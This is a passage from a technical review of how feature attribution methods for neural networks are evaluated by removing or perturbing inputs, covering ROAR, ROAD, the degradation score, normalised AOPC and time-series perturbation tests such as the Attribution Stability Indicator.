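$$\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

and the second term is almost never zero. The 12 features let the model estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. If correctness means naming the inputs that the model uses, a high rank for these features isn't obviously wrong. The fall in accuracy without retraining was at least partly real evidence about that model.

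ROAR also seems to favour attributions that mark solid areas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. With 10% of pixels kept on ImageNet, the retrained networks reached 70.38% accuracy for Integrated Gradients, 63.60% for random pixels and only 53.38% for VarGrad on gradients, the method with the best ROAR result. Hooker and colleagues thought this test distinguished poorly between methods because most scored within a narrow range. A simpler reading is that scattered pixels summarise a photograph better than one solid patch does, whatever the original network was using.

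Later work supports the suspicion that ROAR favours blurry attributions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that smoothing an attribution map alone improved its result. For Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

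None of this removes distribution shift from tests without retraining. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random ranking in a comparison of popular attribution methods and found that the score falls both because information is missing and because isolated pixels look unnatural. Some researchers instead train the classifier on perturbed inputs from the start, an approach later applied to time series.

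### When the removed area reveals the class

Retraining can let the network classify images by the position of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR paints over it in grey. The new network can learn that a grey patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy then stays perfect, so the good attribution gets the worst possible score.

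Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after replacement, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, the only part that the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. With one fixed replacement colour, a network can easily detect the mask, so the last term is zero and none of the mask's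 information is cancelled.

The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the same kind of network trained on full images.

Noisy linear imputation is a repair designed to make the mask hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't spot the filled pixels by their exact averages.

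Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and computed how well the rankings agreed.

| Rank correlation between | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and original network, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original network, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

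When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad was the best of four related methods in the LeRF order and the worst in the MoRF order. With the new replacement values, it was the best in both orders.

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD's bigger advantage is that it tests the network that the attribution is supposed to explain.

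ROAD replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so this average restores much of the information in an isolated pixel. An attribution that marks scattered pixels will therefore score poorly even if the network used them. This may be why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry attributions in ROAD as well as in ROAR.

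*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem of replacement values by using artificial images of birds, which remain sensible images when a whole body part is removed. Nobody can remove parts this cleanly from ordinary photographs, so the method complements tests on real data but can't replace them.

### Rankings that depend on the replacement value

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined how much these objections matter when choosing the best attribution method. Using one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, replacing up to 100 pixels per image with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

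When the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF), gradient times input (each gradient multiplied by the pixel's value) ranked first if the average colour replaced the removed pixels, and SHAP ranked first if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first (LeRF), the choice of colour did not affect the ranking, but the ranking was the reverse of the MoRF one, with the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last.

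Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting such an area with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. An edge detector therefore does well in the LeRF order without using any information about the network. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, and the LeRF order removes the most negative pixels first. These methods did worse than random overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less. For most of the other images, the confidence was already close to 1, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise it.

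They also asked whether the AOPC ranks the methods in the same way from one image to the next. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for the MoRF order with the average colour. It dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, and to 0.13 with random colours as well. The scores also depended on the class, with frogs getting generally better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes.

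Alpha may be low because one attribution method really is better for some images and another for others, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the test is broken. But when alpha is low, a method's average AOPC over thousands of images is weak evidence of whether to trust its attribution for a single image. The experiment covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general result.

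### The degradation score

When the MoRF and LeRF orders disagree, one option is to use both. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) measured the area between the two curves, now often called the degradation score. They objected to using the MoRF curve alone because neural networks are sensitive to subtle changes, so changing a region can disrupt the output even if the region contains nothing meaningful. The LeRF curve also tests whether the remaining regions are enough for the classification.

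The score is the average gap between the two curves over the replacement steps. Suppose an image of a dog has ten regions and the test stops after five replacements, so the curves don't have to meet at the end.

| Regions replaced | LeRF score | MoRF score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
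| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The gaps at the five steps add up to 3.09, so the score, which is their average, is 0.618. A random ranking would score about 0, and reversing a ranking changes the sign of its score. Including step 0 in the average, as Samek and colleagues did for the area between the curves, lowers the score to 0.515.

Schulz and colleagues also rescaled the network's outputs before computing the area:

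$$s(x) = \frac{p(y \mid x) - b}{t_1 - b}$$

Here $t_1$ is the network's average top score on the original images and $b$ is its average output on fully degraded ones. Since $b$ cancels in the gap between the curves, the rescaling divides the degradation score by $t_1 - b$. With $t_1 = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, the score of 0.618 becomes 0.687. This stops a confident network from getting a higher score merely because its output can drop further.

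On a ResNet-50 with regions of 8 by 8 pixels, random attributions scored 0.000, Integrated Gradients 0.401, Grad-CAM 0.536 and the new method from Schulz and colleagues 0.573. Gradients scored 0.002 with their signs and 0.287 without them, so the treatment of negative attributions again made a large difference. The new method's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is better, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings to maximise the degradation score but ran the competing methods with the settings their inventors recommended.

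Like the area between the curves, the degradation score is 0 for every ranking, even a correct one, if a network relies equally on all regions. If the regions differ only slightly, even a perfect ranking scores low. Suppose five of ten regions contribute 0.11 each to the network's score and the other five contribute 0.09 each. A perfect ranking then produces gaps of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 between the curves, and a degradation score of only 0.06.

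The case for combining the two orders became stronger in 2024. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked six attribution methods and a random baseline under 40 versions of the test. They varied the number of regions from 25 to 5,000 and used two networks and five perturbation methods, ranging from filling in the average colour to generating realistic content with a diffusion model. The MoRF order produced 17 different rankings and the LeRF order produced 23, so a researcher could probably make a preferred method rank first by choosing the right version of the test.

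In one example, Integrated Gradients beats LRP and gradient maps in the MoRF order when the replacement pixels come from random training images, but comes last of the three when they come from the diffusion model. The opposite happens in the LeRF order.

Blücher and colleagues explain the disagreement with the curve for a random order of removal. Call the area under it $R$. No MoRF curve can have an area below 0, so the most an attribution can gain over random is $R$. No LeRF curve can have an area above 1, so there the most it can gain is $1 - R$. Pasting in pieces of other photographs confuses a network quickly and makes $R$ small. If $R$ is 0.2, the MoRF test has little room to separate good attributions from bad ones, while the LeRF test has plenty. Realistic replacements make $R$ large and reverse the situation. Adding the two gains removes $R$ altogether:

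$$(R - \mathrm{MoRF}) + (\mathrm{LeRF} - R) = \mathrm{LeRF} - \mathrm{MoRF}$$

Blücher and colleagues call this sum the symmetric relevance gain. It is the area between the curves that Samek and colleagues had put in an appendix. Blücher and colleagues credit that appendix and write that nobody had taken up the idea since, but they appear to have missed the degradation score.

With the combined measure, the 40 versions of the test produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Scores also varied less. For LRP, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0110 for the MoRF gain, 0.0128 for the LeRF gain and 0.0005 for their sum.

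The rankings are much more consistent, but they can still be wrong, because a bias shared by all 40 versions would remain in the combined score. Blücher and colleagues also describe the best possible score as always 1, but this is only a theoretical ceiling. Getting close to it would require the network's score to vanish at the first MoRF replacement and stay intact until the last LeRF replacement, which happens only if the network relies on a single region.

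Their final comparison used 25 regions. Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same replacement values as the test and 0.40 with the least favourable ones, still ahead of LRP at 0.35 and Integrated Gradients at 0.23. Matching the test's replacement values therefore gives an attribution method an advantage, but in this case the advantage was too small to explain why Shapley values scored highest.

Researchers have since adopted the combined score. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses it on three image networks, on the grounds that either order alone is unreliable. *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports the area between the curves for 1,000 images, replacing removed pixels with the average colour, and then repeats the test with blurring because the result depends on the replacement. It also fixes the settings of its attribution method before using those images, which earlier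 comparisons often failed to do.

### Scores from different networks

None of these repairs makes scores comparable between networks. The normalised AOPC of Edin and colleagues does so by placing each score on a scale from the worst to the best that any order of removal could reach. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had recommended a similar approach, comparing every attribution with both a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find.

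For all but the shortest texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the two limits with beam search. The search tries removing each input and keeps the $B$ choices that lower the score the most. For each of these, it tries removing each remaining input as well, again keeps the best $B$, and repeats until no inputs remain. A second run, which keeps the choices with the smallest falls, approximates the lower limit.

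For $N$ inputs, each run takes about $BN^2$ evaluations of the network, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC. With $B = 5$, a text of 100 words took around a minute and one of 512 word pieces about ten minutes. An image with 600 regions would need roughly 1.8 million evaluations, which is why the method has so far suited text better than photographs.

Beam search can also miss the best order. If either of two words is enough for a network's prediction, removing one changes nothing, so a narrow search may discard that choice before it tries removing both. Edin and colleagues suspect this is why one dataset of news articles required $B = 1{,}000$. When the search misses the true upper limit, attributions look better than they are, and a normalised score can exceed 1.

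Normalising AOPC is worth the extra work mainly when comparing networks. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw AOPC values across models, for example to show that a new training technique makes models easier to explain. They recommend normalising even when two networks differ only in their random seed.

Normalisation didn't remove all the differences between networks either. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for one language model and 0.44 for another, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines its inputs in ways that break the assumptions behind current attribution methods, such as that each word contributes independently. They haven't tested this by looking inside the model.

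## The first tests on time series, 2019 to 2023

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, ran the first perturbation analysis of time series classifiers. They wanted an automatic test because even experts can rarely judge a heatmap of sensor readings by eye. They adapted the test from images but had to rethink the replacement values.

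### Why readings are harder to replace than pixels

In a time series, a zero may itself indicate an anomaly. If a pressure sensor normally reads between 3 and 5, a zero could mean that it has failed. Overwriting the most relevant points with zeros would then give the classifier new evidence for the class "fault". Standardised series have the same problem because zero is their average reading. A stretch of average readings where a heartbeat should be is just as anomalous.

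Neighbouring points also depend on each other. Suppose the readings rise and fall smoothly through a peak: 0, 2, 3, 2, 0. If an attribution marks only the top of the peak and the test sets it to zero, the series becomes 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. It now has two narrow peaks instead of one broad one, so the test has added a new pattern as well as removing a reading.

Finally, a classifier may respond to a slope or a trough rather than to particular values. Schlegel and colleagues worried that a classifier could learn a general shape well enough to ignore a few odd points. Perturbing the points an attribution marked would then barely change the classifier's accuracy, and the attribution would look bad even if it had marked exactly the right ones.

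### Replacing the top tenth at once

The 2019 test replaces, in one step, every point whose relevance score is above a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of the scores. With that threshold, it replaces 50 points in a series of 500. It then compares the classifier's accuracy on the original and the altered test data.

This is quick, but it gives a single number instead of a perturbation curve. Replacing the first five of the 50 points may have been enough to lower the accuracy, or all 50 may have been needed, so the test is a poor measure of compactness. Šimić and colleagues add that replacing everything at once hides fluctuations in the class score, which can reveal a bad ranking or an unsuitable perturbation method. Accuracy is also less sensitive than the class score, because it doesn't change when the score of the predicted class drops from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class problem.

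Schlegel and colleagues used four perturbation methods. Two of them change only the relevant points:

- Zero sets each relevant point to 0.
- Inverse replaces the value $x_i$ with $\max(x) - x_i$, where $\max(x)$ is the highest value in the series.

The other two were new, and change a short subsequence that starts at each relevant point:

- Swap reverses the order of the values in the subsequence.
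- Mean replaces all of them with their average.

The table shows the four methods applied to a made-up series of six readings. The fourth reading is the relevant one, and the subsequences are three readings long.

| Perturbation method | Resulting series |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 2.0, 1.0, −0.5, −1.1, −1.4 |
| Zero | 0, 2.0, 1.0, **0**, −1.1, −1.4 |
| Inverse | 0, 2.0, 1.0, **2.5**, −1.1, −1.4 |
| Swap | 0, 2.0, 1.0, **−1.4, −1.1, −0.5** |
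| Mean | 0, 2.0, 1.0, **−1.0, −1.0, −1.0** |

Swap reverses the order of the readings without changing their values, so a fall becomes a rise. Mean replaces the readings with their average, which keeps the level but flattens the slope. If accuracy drops after a swap, the classifier was probably using the order of the readings and not only their values.

Any of these changes can do damage wherever it lands, so Schlegel and colleagues also gave the points random relevance scores and changed the same number of them. If an attribution method works, the accuracy $q$ should satisfy

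$$q(x) \ge q(x_{\text{random}}) > q(x_{\text{relevant}}).$$

Random changes may or may not hurt, but changing the relevant points has to hurt more.

### What the 2019 results can and cannot separate

The experiment covered ten datasets. Nine came from the UCR archive, including FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and the two sets of fetal ECGs, and the tenth was a collection of heartbeats with and without arrhythmia. Schlegel and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (CNN) with one convolutional layer, and an LSTM, a network that processes the series step by step and carries forward information from earlier steps. When the paper behind a dataset supplied its own network, a variant of ResNet, they used that as well.

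The next table shows how much accuracy fell relative to the unaltered data, averaged over the datasets. Each cell lists the results for zero, inverse, swap and mean, in that order.

| Relevance from | CNN | ResNet | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.24 / 0.45 / 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.42 / 0.23 / 0.22 |
| LRP | 0.44 / 0.39 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.13 |
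| DeepLIFT | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.21 / 0.06 / 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.25 / 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.40 / 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Random scores | 0.17 / 0.45 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.21 / 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.03 / 0.03 |

The last row matters most because it shows that this version of the test can't distinguish a good attribution from a meaningless one. On the CNN, inverting the points marked by gradients or DeepLIFT lowers performance by 0.45, the same as inverting random points. LRP does worse than random, and SHAP does better by only 0.01.

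The likely reason is the formula for inverse. In a standardised series, it turns an average reading into the highest value in the series and a below-average reading into something even higher, like the 2.5 in the example above. Inverting a tenth of the points therefore fills the series with spikes that were absent from the classifier's training data, and their positions hardly matter. This is an extreme form of the distribution shift that critics of pixel removal had described.

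The two new methods, swap and mean, do better. Across 15 combinations of network and attribution method, the attribution beats random scores in 12 with swap and 13 with mean, compared with 6 with inverse and 10 with zero. Schlegel and colleagues concluded that their sequence methods show the expected ordering more clearly, and these counts support that. Swap and mean change more points than zero does, yet they do less damage in random places, probably because the new values stay close to the old ones.

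Schlegel and colleagues also concluded that SHAP works robustly on all three networks. It is the only attribution method that beats random scores in all twelve columns, although in one column the margin is 0.01. LIME falls below random in eight columns, which they blame on the large number of inputs and on LIME's linear model. The first explanation seems likely, since LIME must learn a separate coefficient for each of up to several hundred points.

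The row of zeros for DeepLIFT on the LSTM looks like a fault in the experiment. Even random changes caused a drop of at least 0.03, so changing a tenth of each series should have had some effect. Perhaps DeepLIFT gave every point the same score. No point would then lie above the 90th percentile, and the test would change nothing.

The averages also combine datasets with different numbers of classes. In a balanced two-class dataset, a classifier that has lost all its evidence still gets about half of its predictions right. In the two fetal ECG datasets, which have 42 classes, it gets only about 2% right, so these datasets can shift the average much more than the others. The ResNet figures may also cover fewer datasets than the CNN and LSTM figures, so comparing the networks is risky.

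Schlegel and colleagues called their results preliminary, and the next year most of the team published a plan for a much larger study. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing 15 attribution methods on six kinds of network with seven perturbation methods, covering forecasting and regression as well as classification. The team also planned to add random baselines that change 10% more or 10% fewer points than the attribution-based perturbation does.

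The plan includes three rules for choosing the relevant points. One takes the top 5%, another takes every point with a normalised score above a fixed value such as 0.8, and the third sets the threshold at

$$\max(r) - 0.1\,(\max(r) - \mathrm{mean}(r)).$$

This third threshold doesn't seem to equal the 95th percentile of normally distributed scores, as the plan says it does. Among 500 such scores, the highest usually lies about 3 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the threshold at about 2.7. Only one or two points exceed it, whereas 25 would exceed the 95th percentile. The two thresholds could therefore test very different things.

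### Twelve attribution methods and no winner

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, made a broader comparison in *Time to Focus*, testing twelve attribution methods on six datasets. They used a version of the image network AlexNet that they had adapted to time series, and computed attributions for 100 test series per dataset.

Their main test is a form of insertion that starts from a flat line of zeros and records how many readings the network needs before its predictions agree with the original ones. The table gives the share of readings needed for 90%, 95% and 100% agreement on two of the datasets. (Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)

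| Attribution method | FordA (engine noise) | ECG5000 (heartbeats) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 33% / 61% / 98% | 13% / 14% / 83% |
| Occlusion | 43% / 55% / 96% | 9% / 15% / 46% |
| Feature ablation | 44% / 52% / 82% | 6% / 9% / 60% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 65% / 79% / 97% | 10% / 18% / 71% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% / 79% / 98% | 11% / 18% / 38% |
| Gradients | 88% / 93% / 100% | 32% / 37% / 75% |
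| KernelSHAP | 90% / 94% / 98% | 8% / 15% / 84% |

KernelSHAP was the worst of the twelve methods on FordA at the 90% level, but among the best on ECG5000. Results also varied more between datasets than between methods. On an artificial dataset of series with single-point anomalies, every method reached 90% agreement with only 1% of the readings, so this result doesn't show which method is best.

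Each dataset has 100 series, so each percentage point of agreement is one series. The figures for 100% agreement therefore depend entirely on the series that requires the largest share, and the gap between 90% and 95% depends on five series. For Integrated Gradients on the anomaly dataset, the required share rises from 3% at 95% agreement to 99% at 100% agreement. The figures for 90% are probably the safest to compare.

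Mercier and colleagues added several measures that earlier work on time series had left out. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues had introduced for images, tests whether the attribution predicts how the class score will change. For random perturbations $I$ of the input, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top} r - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the change that the relevance scores $r$ imply, and the second is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better. Unlike a perturbation curve, infidelity depends on the size of the scores, not just their ranking.

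In practice, infidelity hardly separated the methods. All twelve scored between 0.790 and 0.846 on ECG5000, and chance differences between the random perturbations could account for nearly that whole range. Feature ablation and feature permutation (which shuffles values instead of overwriting them) must have produced practically the same attributions, because their figures for agreement, sensitivity and continuity are identical on all six datasets. Yet their infidelity on ECG5000 is 0.846 and 0.795. The conclusion that gradient methods are better on infidelity therefore looks doubtful.

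Sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes very slightly, and continuity is the average difference between the scores of neighbouring points. Lower values count as better for both. Neither measures correctness, and an attribution that never changes has a perfect sensitivity of 0 even if it is wrong. Dynamask, which learns a mask that marks each point as either important or not, had a sensitivity of 0 on every dataset, but on a dataset of brain recordings it needed all the readings to reach 90% agreement, while guided backpropagation needed 2%.

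The last group of tests checks whether attributions depend on the network. Mercier and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the new attributions with the originals. For most methods, the correlation fell by at least 0.5 even when only the upper layers were random. It stayed high for guided backpropagation, although that method had the best agreement score on FordA. Guided backpropagation may be marking prominent parts of the signal that almost any network would need. Marking those parts helps to restore the prediction but reveals little about how this particular network reached it.

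Overall, methods that perturb the input did better on agreement, sensitivity and continuity, while gradient methods were much faster. Mercier and colleagues concluded that no method was best on every measure and that the choice should depend on the application. This is sensible for speed or smoothness but less satisfying for correctness, because the measures relevant to correctness gave conflicting results for guided backpropagation.

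Some of the same researchers then applied the full deletion and insertion curves to time series. Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022), in *TimeREISE*, adapted the random masks of RISE to hide different time steps in different channels, and tested the method on an InceptionTime network. TimeREISE had an average deletion area of 0.252, compared with 0.322 for the next best method, and an average insertion area of 0.751, compared with 0.665. It had the best deletion score on 13 datasets but the best insertion score on only two. TimeREISE computes its scores by multiplying parts of the input by zero, and insertion starts from a line of mean values, which is also zero for standardised data. As with occlusion methods on images, this match probably gives it some advantage. Infidelity again did not separate the methods, whose average scores differed by only 0.011.

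### Lowering the threshold until the label flips

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) used a relevance threshold, as the 2019 test had, but lowered it in steps. They first replaced the points above the 99th percentile of relevance, then those above the 98th, and so on down to the 25th. For each series, they stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. They then counted the series whose label had changed.

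They used 16 perturbation methods, which Šimić and colleagues later expanded to 23. Nine of the 16 change single points, for example to zero, to the highest value in the dataset or to a value outside its range. The other seven make similar changes to stretches, each covering 10% of the series. Two pairs of methods were duplicates, which leaves 14 distinct methods. Replacing points with the mean of their own series gave exactly the same counts as replacing them with zero, because the mean of a standardised series is zero. The same happened for stretches.

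The study covered seven attribution methods and the training series of three datasets.

| Dataset | Series | Flips with single points set to zero | Most flips with any method | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 1,743–1,746 (Occlusion: 2,029) | 2,088 (58%) | Gradients, stretches set below the normal range |
| FordB | 3,636 | 1,777 (Occlusion: 1,614) | 3,472 (95%) | KernelSHAP, stretches set to zero |
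| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | 7,227–8,782 (Occlusion: 5,249) | 8,906 (99.8%) | KernelSHAP, points set to the dataset's maximum |

Baer and colleagues summarise these results as showing that, for most datasets, no perturbation method flipped more than 60% of the series. That is true of FordA. On FordB it is true of 13 of the 16 methods; the other three set whole stretches to zero or to a mean. On ElectricDevices, every attribution method except Occlusion flipped more than 60% of the series, whatever the replacement.

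On FordA, with all nine single-point methods, six of the seven attribution methods flipped between 1,743 and 1,746 series, almost exactly the size of one of the two classes. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, found the same pattern more directly with two other networks, whose predictions on FordA flipped in only one direction. They suspect that the networks learned to recognise one class and assign everything else to the other. Baer and colleagues later suggested instead a bias linking the replacement value to a class. Under either explanation, the count depends much more on the classifier than on the attributions.

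The number of flips also doesn't show how early they happen. By the time the threshold reaches the 25th percentile, the test has replaced three quarters of the points, and a series that flips then counts as much as one that flips after five replacements. On FordB, KernelSHAP's 3,472 flips mostly came after many replacements, which Schlegel and Keim describe as an unwanted pattern. Without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to tell how many of these flips would have happened with any order.

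The stretches may also favour scattered attributions. In FordA and FordB, a stretch is 50 readings long, and five points lie above the 99th percentile. If each point has its own stretch, perturbing five points far apart can alter 250 readings, or half the series, while perturbing five neighbouring points alters only 54.

The continuity scores from *Time to Focus* fit this explanation. On FordA, the average jump between neighbouring scores was 0.197 for KernelSHAP, 0.123 for gradients, 0.086 for Integrated Gradients, 0.081 for Gradient SHAP and 0.054 for Occlusion. The methods ranked in the same order when Schlegel and Keim set stretches of FordB to zero, which flipped 3,472 series with KernelSHAP, 3,425 with gradients, 2,903 with Integrated Gradients, 2,535 with Gradient SHAP and 1,557 with Occlusion. The networks and datasets differ, so this isn't proof, but noisy attributions may have scored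 better because the test destroyed more of the input when using them.

Schlegel and Keim recommend KernelSHAP if time allows and plain gradients if it doesn't, but these were the two worst of the twelve methods on FordA in the agreement test. On ElectricDevices, KernelSHAP beat DeepLIFT by 22 series out of 8,926, and its results vary from run to run because it relies on sampling. On FordA, both methods did best when the replacement values were outside the normal range of the data, which Schlegel and Keim compare to an adversarial attack.

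Their advice on method is more convincing than their ranking. The best attribution method on FordA changed from gradients to Occlusion when the perturbation used zeros instead of out-of-range values, so they recommend using several perturbation methods and combining the results. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which describes software for generating artificial test series, cites the study as evidence that perturbation scores are sensitive to such choices.

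Schlegel and Keim also propose a "perturbation analysis card" for reporting each experiment. It restores much of the information missing from the count by showing which classes flipped, how many points the test had replaced by then, and how far the altered series lie from the originals. For FordB, the card helped them notice that the classifier had probably learned a shortcut. That network was 99% accurate on the training data but only 70% accurate on the test data. They deliberately analysed the training series to look for such shortcuts, which is reasonable, but it means that their ranking of attribution methods comes from badly overfitted networks.

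### The Attribution Stability Indicator

Schlegel and Keim designed the Attribution Stability Indicator (ASI) because so many attribution methods produced the same number of flips. It combines four measurements for each series:

- whether the predicted label stays the same ($b = 1$) or flips ($b = 0$);
- how far the class probabilities move from $p$ to $p'$;
- how similar the attribution $r$ of the original series is to the attribution $r'$ of the altered one;
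- how similar the altered series $x'$ is to the original $x$.

They want the label and the probabilities to change a lot and the series to change very little. They also want the attribution to change, on the grounds that a different prediction should have a different explanation. The formula is

$$\mathrm{ASI} = \frac{1}{4}\Big[w_1 b + w_2\big(1 - J(p, p')\big) + w_3\,c(r, r') + w_4\big(1 - c(x, x')\big)\Big],$$

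and lower is better. The function $c$ is the ordinary correlation $\rho$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 as $(\rho + 1)/2$. $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if the two predictions have no class in common:

$$J(p, p') = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p' \,\|\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + p').$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, with logarithms to base 2.

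Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.9 to 0.2 in a two-class problem. The label flips, so $b = 0$, and $J$ is about 0.63. If the correlation is 0.2 between the two attributions and 0.8 between the two series, the four terms are 0, 0.37, 0.6 and 0.1. With all weights equal to 1, the ASI is 0.27.

Users can set the weights according to what matters most to them, but the weights can also produce odd results. Schlegel and Keim define them as lying between 0 and 1, then use 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3 in their main experiment. The ASI can reach 1.25 with these values, although they give its range as 0 to 1. They say they chose these weights to get a large distance between the attributions, yet the term for the attributions has a weight of only 0.5, while the similarity of the series has a weight of 3.

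Suppose the perturbation method sets readings to zero, and an attribution marks only readings that are already zero. Neither the series nor the prediction changes, and the ASI with these weights is 0.50. Now take the successful flip from the example, but let the altered series have no correlation with the original. Its ASI is 0.54, which is worse, even though this attribution found points the prediction depended on and the first changed nothing. With equal weights, the first attribution scores 0.75 and the second 0.37, which is the right order.

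The term for the attributions is also questionable. It rewards any change in the attributions after the perturbation, so a method that produced random scores each time would do well on it. The sensitivity measure of Mercier and colleagues instead rewards attributions for staying the same. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since sensitivity uses tiny perturbations that should leave the prediction intact. But the ASI applies the term even if the label hasn't flipped, and then there is no clear reason why the explanation should change.

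Schlegel and Keim tested the ASI on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices, with five attribution methods and two networks. The scores varied much more than the number of flips, as they had hoped, but a wider spread doesn't show that the scores measure correctness. For their main evidence, they projected the attributions onto a plane and checked visually whether the classes formed separate clusters. With the CNN on FordA and FordB, the clusters looked better when the ASI scores followed a bell-shaped distribution. However, gradients had the lowest, and so best, ASI on FordB without producing such clusters. On ElectricDevices, the scores matched reasonable-looking clusters only after they changed the weights to 0.5, 1, 1 and 2.

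They also used only one perturbation method per dataset, the most effective one from their earlier study. They had since added batch normalisation to the CNN to reduce overfitting, which led to fewer flips, and they acknowledge that a different method might now be the most effective. They would like to add a check for altered series that no longer resemble real data. Šimić and colleagues point out that the ASI never perturbs the points with low relevance, so it cannot detect whether changing those points would have flipped the prediction just as easily.

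## Comparing both orders of removal on time series, 2022 to 2025

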